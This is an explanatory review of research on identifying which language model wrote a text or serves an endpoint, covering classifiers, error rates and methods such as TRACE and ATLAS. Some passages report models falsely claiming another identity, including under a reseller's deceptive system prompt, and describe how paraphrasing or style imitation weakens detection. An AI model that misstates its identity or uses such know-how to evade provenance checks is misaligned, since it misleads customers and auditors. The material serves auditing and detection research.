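# Identifying language models from their outputs alone

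## What an output fingerprint is and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), DeepSeek and many other developers offer such models. People use them through chat websites, other companies' products, or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In most of these settings, the user sees only text and has to trust that it came from the named model. But models differ in the words they tend to use, the length of their answers, the way they lay out lists, and even the number they give when asked for a random one. A fingerprint is a measurable pattern of this kind that helps distinguish a model from others and that nobody deliberately added.

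Customers can use fingerprints to check that they are getting the model they pay for, and developers can use them to find out whether someone is running their model in breach of its licence. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint* that attackers can use fingerprints too, by identifying the model behind a service and then choosing attacks that exploit that model's known weaknesses.

### How a model produces text

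Models work on tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, write as

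$$P(Y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the reply.

Because the probabilities multiply, small differences between models compound quickly. If model A gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than model B does, the passage is about 14,000 times as probable under A. In real text, some tokens will be more probable under B, but text that A wrote is on average more probable under A, unless the two models assign exactly the same probabilities.

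A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. The software raises every probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and close to zero the more likely token is chosen nearly every time. Above zero, the same question can get different answers, so a fingerprint is a property of the distribution of answers, and a single reply is one draw from it. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked Google's Gemma-3-27B for a random digit in fresh conversations, and 94% of the answers were 3. One "3" from an unknown model is weak evidence that the model is Gemma, because any model can produce it, but 47 in 50 attempts would be much stronger evidence.

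Two models give different distributions because their developers trained them differently. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, it learns from example conversations and from rewards for preferred answers, which shapes how formal it is, how much it hedges, when it refuses, and whether it uses bullet points.

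*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) illustrates how much the second stage can change a model. Zhong gave one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, further training in 60 separate runs, using the same prompts in the same order. The reward for each answer was a number that the model itself supplied. The resulting models behaved very differently. One produced claims of human-like feelings, another wrote like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and it is an extreme case because no outside standard guided the training. Commercial developers do train towards a standard, though each has its own.

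Li, Zhang and Meng measured the resulting differences on four small models, two successive versions of Meta's Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each model five questions under ten combinations of sampling settings, which gave 50 replies per model, and then computed the probability that each of the four models assigned to every reply. Each model generally gave the highest probability to its own replies, even though the four included another version from the same family.

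The distribution also depends on what comes before the question. Most services place a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user often cannot see, ahead of the user's message. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, came across its effect when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pair pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of rival models. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o sorted 90% of the words in its own favour against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, with no system prompt, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, about what chance would produce. Adding one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT brought them back above 90%, and a line telling it that it was the rival pushed them below 1%. Anyone comparing GPT-4o's answers from the website with its answers from the API would have wrongly concluded that they came from two different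 models. Every method that compares new outputs with a reference sample, a set of outputs known to come from a particular model, risks the same error.

### Four tasks under one name

Researchers use the word "fingerprinting" for several jobs that call for different evidence.

| Task | What the investigator has | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source of a found text | A text that someone generated for another purpose | Which model wrote this? |
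| Naming the model behind an endpoint | The ability to send questions | Which model answers here? |
| Verifying a claimed model | The ability to send questions, and a reference sample | Is this the model it is said to be? |
| Inferring lineage | Outputs of two or more models | Does one of them descend from the other? |

In passive identification, the investigator has only found text and cannot ask for more. An endpoint, which is one address where one provider serves a model under a stated name, allows active identification. The investigator sends it probes, which are questions chosen because models answer them differently, and can repeat them as often as the budget allows. Verification is narrower and tests one statement about one claimed model. A failed test suggests substitution, meaning that the provider is serving a different model, but does not identify that model. Lineage is the descent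 of one model from another through further training.

Suppose a company trains Llama 3.3 further on its own customer-service records and offers the result under the name "Llama 3.3". A verification test should reject the claim, because the endpoint does not serve the model that Meta published. A lineage test should find that the model descends from Llama 3.3. A method that picks the nearest name from a list will probably return "Llama 3.3" as well, which is reasonable as a nearest match but would mislead a customer who wanted the original. A fingerprint used to test lineage should survive further training, while one used for verification should change when the model does.

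Fingerprints differ from watermarks and planted keys. A watermark is a statistical bias that a developer adds to the choice of tokens, and a planted key is a secret question that the developer has trained the model to answer in a set way. *FLIPS* (2026) bases the distinction on whether anyone embedded anything beforehand, though some authors also call planted keys fingerprints. An investigator with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, while one with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Shao and colleagues report that comparing weights directly gives near-perfect results and that methods limited to outputs are less reliable, because outputs vary between samples and keep only part of the information in the weights.

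### Why asking the model does not work

A language model can give the wrong name when asked the obvious question, "Which model are you?" It has no internal label to look up, so it continues the text in the most likely way, with a name that comes from its training data or the system prompt. Recent pre-training text contains many sentences in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. Unless post-training firmly teaches the model its own name, it may give the most common one.

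*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found such confusion in seven of 27 models. In one well-known case, Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI link. People suspected that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT, but iFlytek blamed overlapping training data. The researchers compared the outputs of the confused models with those of the models they named, found clearly different distributions, and concluded that the wrong names were errors rather than signs of a copied model. This is good evidence against simple rebranding, but it does not rule out distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can pass on a name along with many other traits.

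In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models still named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, hiding the question in stories, puzzles and pictures and following up as many as three times when a model evaded it. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a flat claim to a false identity, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Because the questions were designed to cause slips, these rates are higher than plain questions would produce. More important for identification, the rates change quickly between versions, so a characteristic wrong name can disappear with the next update. Moonshot's Kimi went from 61% to 11% between K2.5 and K2.6, and Alibaba's Qwen Plus went from 74% to 14% between 3.5 and 3.6.

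A model's answer about its own identity may be correct but too coarse. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the newest Claude and OpenAI models, with no system prompt, which model they were. The models got the family right but not the version or the tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus in Anthropic's range. A customer who pays for Sonnet and receives the cheaper Haiku could not detect the substitution from the reply "I am Claude".

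Tian tested the case that matters most in an audit, where someone has a reason to deceive. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, so an honest DeepSeek endpoint would look fraudulent to anyone who identified models by asking them. Tian then added a system prompt like one a relay (a reseller that passes requests on to models run by others) might use, and every substitute gave the claimed model's name. If the genuine model and the substitute both say "I am Claude" every time, the answer is equally likely from either and so is no evidence of which one is responding.

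### How to read the error figures

Accuracy, the share of cases in which a method names the right model, is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would be right. With $k$ equally common candidates, guessing is right once in $k$ tries on average. Sun and colleagues' method was 97.1% accurate on five chatbots, where guessing would be 20% accurate. Li, Zhang and Meng's method was 80.6% accurate on the harder task of choosing among 27 models, where guessing would be 3.7% accurate. These guessing rates apply only if the candidates are equally common. If ChatGPT wrote 80% of the texts in a collection, a program that always answered "ChatGPT" would be 80% accurate.

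A verification test can fail by flagging an honest endpoint or by passing a substituted one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish the two errors. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test flags, and the miss rate is the share of substitutions that it passes. Most tests score how closely the outputs resemble the claimed model's and flag anything below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more substitutes but also flags more honest providers. The actual false-positive rate can differ from the intended one, so it has to be measured on honest cases that were not used to set the threshold. Tian, for instance, set the threshold so that 5% of the claimed model's own replies should fall below it, but on replies not used to set it, the false-positive rate was between 6% and 10%.

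To compare methods without choosing a threshold for each, researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. If a test flags 6% of honest cases and misses 6% of substitutions at the same threshold, its equal error rate is 6%. This measure is useful for ranking methods but less useful for deciding whom to accuse, because an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations will use a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

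All of these figures depend on which models were tested. In a closed set the true model is among the candidates, while in an open set it may be missing from them, and a classifier that can only choose from its list will then name the wrong model, perhaps with high confidence. One of Tian's classifiers covered 11 models, including DeepSeek but not MiniMax M3. When the claimed model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, it correctly classified 98% of DeepSeek's replies as not coming from Sol, but only 68% of MiniMax's. When the claimed model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 97% for both. An unfamiliar model can therefore be easy or hard to reject, and results on familiar models don't predict which.

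The last number an auditor needs is one that no test supplies: how common substitution is to begin with. Take 100 endpoints, 10 of which serve a substitute, and a test that misses 5% of substitutions and falsely flags 3% of honest endpoints. It flags about 9.5 of the 10 substituted endpoints and 2.7 of the 90 honest ones. Of roughly 12 flags, then, 2.7 are wrong, or about one in five, although the test itself errs only 3% of the time on honest providers. In general, if a share $\pi$ of endpoints is substituted, the test catches a share $d$ of those, and its false-positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

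$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With one substituted endpoint in 100 instead of ten, the same test produces about three false flags for every correct one.

Retesting the flagged endpoints eliminates most false positives if the test's errors come from random sampling. A second round would again flag about 9 of the substituted endpoints but, on average, fewer than 0.1 honest ones. Retesting helps far less if an honest endpoint failed for a lasting reason, such as a system prompt that the reference sample lacked, because the endpoint will keep failing while that prompt is in place.

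## Telling five chatbots apart by their ordinary replies

One way to test whether models can be identified from their replies is to give several of them the same prompts, mix up the replies and measure how often a program can match each reply to its model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* with five chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts were ordinary requests from UltraChat, a public collection of mostly synthetic conversations, rather than probes designed to tell models apart.

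The researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chatbots and tested it on another 1,000 from each. They split the prompts the same way for all five, so no test prompt appeared in the training data. From a single reply, the classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was most accurate on Claude, at 99.5%, and least accurate on DeepSeek, at 95.2%, mainly because it attributed 3.8% of DeepSeek's replies to ChatGPT.

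These figures apply only when every reply comes from a model the classifier was trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's replies, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Adding candidates also lowers accuracy, though not by much at this scale. A classifier choosing among ten models was right 92.2% of the time.

### How the classifiers work

The older kind of classifier counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words, characters or parts of speech. Suppose one model writes "Certainly! Citrus fruits, such as lemons, contain vitamin C" and another writes "Based on the text, lemons contain vitamin C". The word pairs "lemons contain", "contain vitamin" and "vitamin C" occur in both sentences, so they don't help tell the models apart. "Such as" occurs only in the first and "based on" only in the second. The three-character n-grams in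 "lemons" are "lem", "emo", "mon" and "ons". Part-of-speech n-grams record "lemons contain" and "cats sleep" as the same pattern, a noun followed by a verb, so they capture grammar without the topic.

From many labelled replies, the program learns a weight for each n-gram. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the probability that model A wrote the text is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

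where $x_j$ is the count of n-gram $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. If training had produced weights of 1 for "certainly", 1.5 for "such as", −2 for "based on" and zero for everything else, the first sentence would score 2.5 and the second −2. The first would then have a 92% probability of coming from model A, and the second 12%. Real classifiers use thousands of n-grams and usually give less weight to those that occur in most texts.

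An embedding classifier uses embeddings instead of a list of features. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Sun and colleagues used LLM2vec, a language model that other researchers had converted to compute embeddings. It computes an embedding for each of the first 512 tokens of a reply and averages them. A final layer turns the average into one score per chatbot, and the classifier picks the chatbot with the highest score. During training, Sun and colleagues adjusted both the final layer and a small set of weights added to the network, so the embeddings came to reflect whatever distinguishes the five chatbots.

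The embedding classifier is more accurate than logistic regression on single words and word pairs, but its decisions are harder to explain. It was right 95.1% of the time on text without punctuation or formatting, against 85.5% for logistic regression. The number of training examples matters more than the choice of network. BERT, an embedding model from 2018, still reached 91.1%, whereas accuracy with only ten training samples was 40.3%. Accuracy levelled off at around 10,000 samples.

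### The forerunner: counting n-grams

The n-gram approach comes from stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which scholars had long used to identify a text's author. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, a preprint that appeared at a workshop in January 2025. They took five published datasets of human and machine writing and counted character, word and part-of-speech n-grams. They then sorted the texts with a gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

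Most of McGovern and colleagues' tests separated human from machine text, but in two the classifier also had to identify which of two models wrote the text. Its average F1 scores on those were 0.94 and 0.91. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On text from GPT-J, an early open model, character n-grams alone scored 0.96, part-of-speech n-grams 0.88 and word n-grams 0.77. The researchers suspect that word n-grams did worst because word choice depends heavily on the topic.

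They also trained detectors on one model's text and measured the share of machine-written texts the detectors caught when the subject or the model family changed. The share fell by one percentage point on a new subject with text from a model in the same family, but by 62 points on familiar subjects with text from an unrelated family. The detectors had therefore learned the features of one family's writing and little about machine writing in general. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) similarly found that detectors trained on essays from one GPT model also worked well on essays from several others.

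Subject did matter on HC3, a dataset of questions with human and ChatGPT answers, where the average F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.818 when the training data lacked the test subject. In another test, rewording the text with DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, cut F1 from 0.992 to 0.761.

### Why sibling models are harder to separate

The embedding classifier was right only 59.8% of the time when distinguishing four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights), compared with 25% for guessing. Models in one family typically share their pre-training data and much of their training procedure, so they assign similar probabilities to most tokens. As a result, many replies are almost equally likely from either of two models in the same family.

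No classifier can get around this overlap. For two equally common models, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on single replies is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_Y \left|P_A(Y) - P_B(Y)\right|,$$

where the sum runs over every possible reply $Y$. If the models never give the same reply, the sum is 2 and the limit is 100%. If their distributions are identical, the sum is zero and the limit is 50%. A real classifier can fall short of the limit, so a high accuracy proves that two models differ, while a low one may only mean that the classifier is poor.

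Within Qwen2.5, accuracy on pairs ranged from 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions to 85.5% for the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) got similar results with Meta's Llama models in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. Using all their features together, they told pairs apart 61% to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. The hardest pair was two sizes of Llama 3.1, and models from different generations were often easier to tell apart.

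Longer samples make it easier to tell related models apart. If the average evidence per token (the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it) is a tenth as large for related models as for unrelated ones, an investigator needs about ten times as much text to reach the same confidence.

Post-training can make otherwise identical models distinguishable. Sun and colleagues distinguished Qwen2.5-7B's replies before and after post-training with 96.8% accuracy. When they trained two unrelated models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the models became hard to tell apart.

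### What gives a model away

To find what in the replies identified the model, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the replies and trained a new classifier on the rest. They did this for the five chatbots and for four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 97.1% | 96.3% |
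| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| *Guessing* | *20%* | *25%* |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, and it lowered accuracy on the chatbots by only about six points. So a large part of the fingerprint is which words a model uses and how often. Shuffling the letters as well leaves little more than letter frequencies and the length of the reply. Letter frequencies are almost identical across models, so length may explain why accuracy stayed above chance.

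Both common words and stock phrases help tell the chatbots apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", often to refer back to the user's text. Openings are especially revealing, and the first token alone was enough for about 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose with more text and began to level off after 256 tokens.

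Layout is a second, partly independent signal. When the researchers replaced all the text with "xxx" and kept only the marks for bold, italics, headings, lists and code, the classifier still identified the chatbot behind nearly three in four replies. GPT-4o tended to put each key point of a list in bold, while Claude wrote many replies with no bold text or headings.

An operator can switch off such habits with an instruction. When Sun and colleagues told the four open models to write plain text without lists or bold, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. When they instead asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, it fell to 93.0%. Identification therefore does not depend on layout or length, at least when the classifier has examples written under the same instruction.

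The prompts matter somewhat more. A classifier trained on replies to UltraChat prompts was 92.4% accurate on replies to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, and 89.9% accurate on replies to prompts from another such collection. The lowest accuracy across all combinations of four prompt collections was 88.3%. But all these replies came from the same four open models under controlled settings, and the chatbots' replies all came through official APIs. Lehr and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o suggests that replies from a website, which has its own system prompt, could look quite different.

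The evidence on sampling settings is less direct. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which setting had produced a reply from Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers were right 50% to 60% of the time on pairs of sampling methods, and 37.9% of the time on five temperatures from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 20%. Since the classifiers had trouble telling the settings apart, changing the temperature within this range probably does little to hide a model. Testing this directly would require training a model classifier on replies generated at one temperature and testing it on replies generated at another.

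### Wording or meaning?

After GPT-4o mini had paraphrased every reply or translated it into Chinese, a classifier could still identify the original chatbot more than 91% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning plays a larger part in identifying the chatbot than the exact choice of words.

The paraphrasing experiment doesn't establish that the fingerprint lies in meaning, because a paraphrase can also keep the order of the points, the number of examples, the rough length and often the layout. The shuffling test, which preserved no sentence's meaning, gave almost the same accuracy as paraphrasing. The results fit better with a fingerprint spread over several features, so that a classifier can make up for the loss of one by relying on others.

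The classifier had also learned from thousands of replies that the same program had rewritten in the same way. Its high accuracy therefore shows that information about the source survives rewriting, but not that a classifier trained on original replies would work on paraphrased ones. An investigator would need the latter when someone has disguised a text. McGovern and colleagues' test with DIPPER is closer to that situation, and their detector lost much of its accuracy.

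Summaries are better evidence about content, because a one-paragraph summary discards the layout and most of the detail. Accuracy on summaries fell to 58.1%, still nearly three times chance, so the chatbots must differ to some extent in what they include. The exact figure is unstable. A second table in Sun and colleagues' published paper gives 63.7% for the same summariser, and 71.5% when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the summaries.

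Modarres and colleagues ran two further checks on eight models, each from a different family. In the first, they classified replies using ready-made embeddings, which people often treat as a measure of meaning. Accuracy fell from 66% to 51% after they trimmed the start and end of each reply and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Embeddings evidently encode a good deal of surface style, so accurate classification with them does not by itself show that the models differ in meaning. In the second check, they trained on English replies and tested on Chinese replies from the same models. Embeddings gave 40% accuracy and simple measures of layout, length and repetition gave 35%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Some of the fingerprint therefore carries over between languages, and layout accounts for part of it.

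### How well this works on newer models

Sun and colleagues collected their chatbot replies between November 2024 and February 2025, and all five chatbots have since had several successors. The models McGovern and colleagues studied are older, mostly from 2023 or before, and did not include GPT-4. The stock phrases of those models are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers repeatedly tested in 2026 whether the method still works.

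For *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained Sun and colleagues' classifier on the oldest of four versions in each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They then asked it to name the family behind new texts of 90 to 220 words. It was 99.6% accurate on the same versions and kinds of writing it was trained on. Accuracy fell to 95.0% on patents and Stack Exchange posts, which were not in its training data, although the models also wrote these under a different system prompt. It fell much further, to 72.0%, on newer versions of the same families, and to 65.3% when both the version and the kind of writing changed.

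Ko and colleagues reduced the loss in accuracy with a method called ATLAS, which applies the probability formula for a whole reply more directly. They adapt a separate copy of one language model to each family's text, then compare the probabilities that the copies assign to each token of the new text. A cap prevents a few unusual tokens from deciding the result. ATLAS was 84.3% accurate on newer versions and 74.3% accurate when the kind of writing changed too. They argue that an ordinary classifier learns any differences that separate the training models, including quirks that disappear in the next version, while ATLAS has to model each family's text as a whole.

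The kind of task also makes a large difference. Modarres and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Logistic regression on all features combined identified the right model 81.4% of the time. This is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, but Modarres and colleagues had more candidate models and only 799 prompts to learn from. Accuracy was 55.9% after a full paraphrase and the removal of surface cues.

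When the classifier was trained on other prompt collections and tested by task, its accuracy was 95% on arguments and advice, 88% on creative writing and 85% on explanations. Accuracy was only 39% on combining given sources and 36% on rewriting a given text. In those two tasks the user supplies most of the content, so the model has fewer choices. *Beyond Via* (2026) supports this, reporting 80% to 90% accuracy on pairs of models that had only polished academic abstracts, and about 60% with four classes. Identifying a model is therefore much less reliable when it edited a person's text than when it composed the text itself.

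Some models are also harder to detect by style than others. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used style features alone to separate human from machine text. Its accuracy was over 90% for most generators but only 79% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B.

By late 2026, identifying the model behind a text no longer always required a specially trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed frontier models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight developers.

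The reasons the frontier models gave show that chatbots' visible habits have changed a lot since "certainly" was a telltale word. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and no comma before the last item of a list; Claude with quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with clichés and invented people who have common names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon largely agreed on these reasons, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

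Desai and colleagues found that how often Fable 5.2 named the exact version correctly depended on how long a model had been public. It was right for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

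## Naming the model behind a text found in the world

A classifier identified which of five chatbots wrote a reply 97.1% of the time, partly because the researchers chose the prompts, left the replies unedited and knew that one of the five had written each reply. A publisher with a suspicious manuscript or a teacher with a suspicious essay doesn't know the prompt or whether anyone edited the text. The text may also be short, and the model that wrote it may not be among the candidates. Researchers have measured the effect of each of these problems, but rarely all of them together.

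### Ten models, 325 books

Books are long enough that an investigator can set aside the problem of short texts and study the other problems. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostWriteBench, a collection of 325 books averaging 49,000 words, written by ten models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each book, the model wrote an outline and then wrote the text in segments, given the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. The prompts also contained excerpts from similar human books in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book because title pages and closing notes could reveal the source.

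They then tested attribution on books in genres that the training books covered, books in genres that were new for the model in question, and books by a model they had left out of training. For the left-out model, the correct answer was that none of the nine candidates had written the book.

### How TRACE turns a book into a fingerprint

Shetty and colleagues' method, TRACE, needs no access to the suspected models. It runs the text through GPT-2, a small, old model, and records how well GPT-2 predicts each token. One version measures this using ranks.

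1. At each position, GPT-2 gives a probability to every one of its roughly 50,000 tokens. TRACE notes the rank of the token that actually comes next. Rank 1 means that it was GPT-2's top guess.
2. TRACE pairs each rank with the one before it. A passage with the ranks 1, 1, 40, 2 gives the pairs (1, 1), (1, 40) and (40, 2).
3. TRACE counts the pairs in a square grid. A grid with a row and a column for every rank would have about 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them empty, so TRACE merges the ranks into 50 bands. The bands are narrow for low ranks, which are common, and wide for high ones.
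4. TRACE builds the same grid for a new text and finds the training book whose grid is closest. It names the model that wrote that book, unless the match is too poor, in which case it answers "unknown".

To measure closeness, TRACE first turns the counts into shares that sum to one. The distance between grids $f$ and $g$ is then

$$d(f,g)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k f_k\log_2\frac{f_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k g_k\log_2\frac{g_k}{m_k}}, \qquad m_k=\frac{f_k+g_k}{2},$$

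where $k$ runs over the cells. Identical grids have a distance of 0, and grids with no filled cell in common have a distance of 1.

A second version of TRACE replaces the rank with GPT-2's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is. Entropy is low after "once upon a", where one continuation is much more likely than the rest, and high at the start of a new sentence. Entropy depends only on the text so far, so this version records what kinds of context a writer creates and in what order. Because entropy is a continuous number, TRACE smooths the pairs into a density map on a 50-by-50 grid. It compares two maps either by the distance above or by the average angle between their surfaces.

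The table gives F1 scores averaged over the models. In each run, half the models had 10 to 35 training books and the other half only three to five. DeTeCtive, included for comparison, is a neural network that learns to place texts from the same source close together.

| Method | Many books: known genres | New genres | Unknown model | Few books: known genres | New genres | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
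| TRACE, ranks | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRACE, entropy (distance) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, entropy (angle) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| N-gram counts | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

When many books are available, n-gram counts match TRACE on known genres and beat it on new ones. TRACE is most useful when there are few examples, as there are just after a model's release. No method handles an unknown model well, and the scores for that task are imprecise. The n-gram score of 0.28, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.35 over three random splits.

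Books by unknown models are hard to reject partly because the threshold is hard to set. In a balanced mix of books by known and unknown models, the entropy versions gave the known model's book the better match 92% of the time. The scores therefore help distinguish known models from unknown ones, but the threshold chosen on a small development set did not reliably reject the unknown ones.

Some unknown models were also far easier to reject than others. The distance version of TRACE scored 0.99 when DeepSeek was the missing model and 0.17 when Qwen3-Max was. Having a close relative among the candidates can't fully explain the low score for Qwen3-Max, because the score was 0.74 for GPT-4.1, which also had one, and 0.32 for Kimi K2, which had none.

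Both entropy versions rejected human authors easily, with a perfect score of 1.00 on Project Gutenberg books by ten writers. Most of those books are old, so the result may not hold for a novelist writing today.

### Unknown prompts and settings

A classifier trained on only one kind of writing can fail badly on another. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), a paper mainly about disguising a text's source, includes a test on undisguised summaries of news, scientific papers, chats and how-to guides. Classifiers trained on one kind of summary were 10 to 70 percentage points less accurate on the others. The loss was smallest between news and how-to guides, and largest when classifiers trained on summaries of scientific papers were tested on summaries of chats.

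Ko and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less with ATLAS, their method, which keeps a separate copy of one language model for each family and compares a text's probability under each copy. Its accuracy was 99.7% under the training conditions and 98.0% on new kinds of writing produced under a different system prompt. They also tested it on OpenTuringBench, a collection of texts from seven small open models. After training on news articles, ATLAS was 95.7% accurate on essays, while Sun and colleagues' classifier fell from 89.9% to 41.1%. That classifier had lost only about five percentage points on Ko and colleagues' own collection, which has four kinds of training text. Variety in the training data may help a good deal, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

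OpenTuringBench also directly tests the effect of temperature, which Sun and colleagues' experiments did not. When the test articles were generated at a higher temperature than the training articles, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 70.2% for Sun and colleagues' classifier and from 99.8% to 89.7% for ATLAS. Temperature can evidently matter more than the difficulty of telling one temperature setting from another had suggested.

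Users can also prompt a model to disguise its style. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on the simpler question of whether a person or a model wrote a passage. The detectors did well on text from plain prompts but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which the model was imitating a given style. Such imitation may also make it harder to tell which model wrote a text, but Epoch AI did not test this.

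### Mixed authorship

In another part of OpenTuringBench, the models revised and continued text that people had written. ATLAS named the right model 41.9% of the time, and Sun and colleagues' classifier did so 28.6% of the time. Guessing would score 14.3%. When each model rewrote its own earlier text, ATLAS was 98.8% accurate. So rewriting alone does little harm to accuracy, and the human text is the more likely cause of the drop.

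This experiment covers models working on human text. The reverse case, in which a student or an editor reworks a model's draft, is at least as common, and its effect probably depends on how much of the draft remains. Ko and colleagues leave open the task of identifying who contributed each part of a document, which would suit both cases.

### How much text is enough?

The length of text needed to identify a model varies by method. The entropy version of TRACE needs about 10,000 tokens before its accuracy levels off, and the rank version about 50,000. Shetty and colleagues call shorter texts an open problem for the method. ATLAS, however, reached 99.7% accuracy on texts of only 90 to 220 words.

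The methods differ in how many example texts they need beforehand. TRACE compares a book with at most a few dozen others per model, while ATLAS learned from about 30,000 texts per family. Even with 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS was 98.7% accurate under conditions like those of its training texts. A short text can be enough if the investigator has many examples produced under similar conditions, but someone who finds an anonymous text rarely knows those conditions.

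### When the true model is not on the list

Ko and colleagues also trained ATLAS on only three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and then gave it texts from other developers' models. It attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7's texts to Claude, and 92.2% of Grok-4.7's and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Consistent attribution is therefore not evidence that the true model is among the candidates.

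As a simple safeguard, ATLAS can reject a text if none of the three adapted copies explains it better than the original model does. This rule rejected 68.2% of the texts from Falcon3-7B and 74.6% of those from Granite-3.0-8B, both small models. But it fails on the models an investigator is most likely to encounter, rejecting at most 0.4% of the texts from any of seven recent, widely used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and Moonshot (Kimi).

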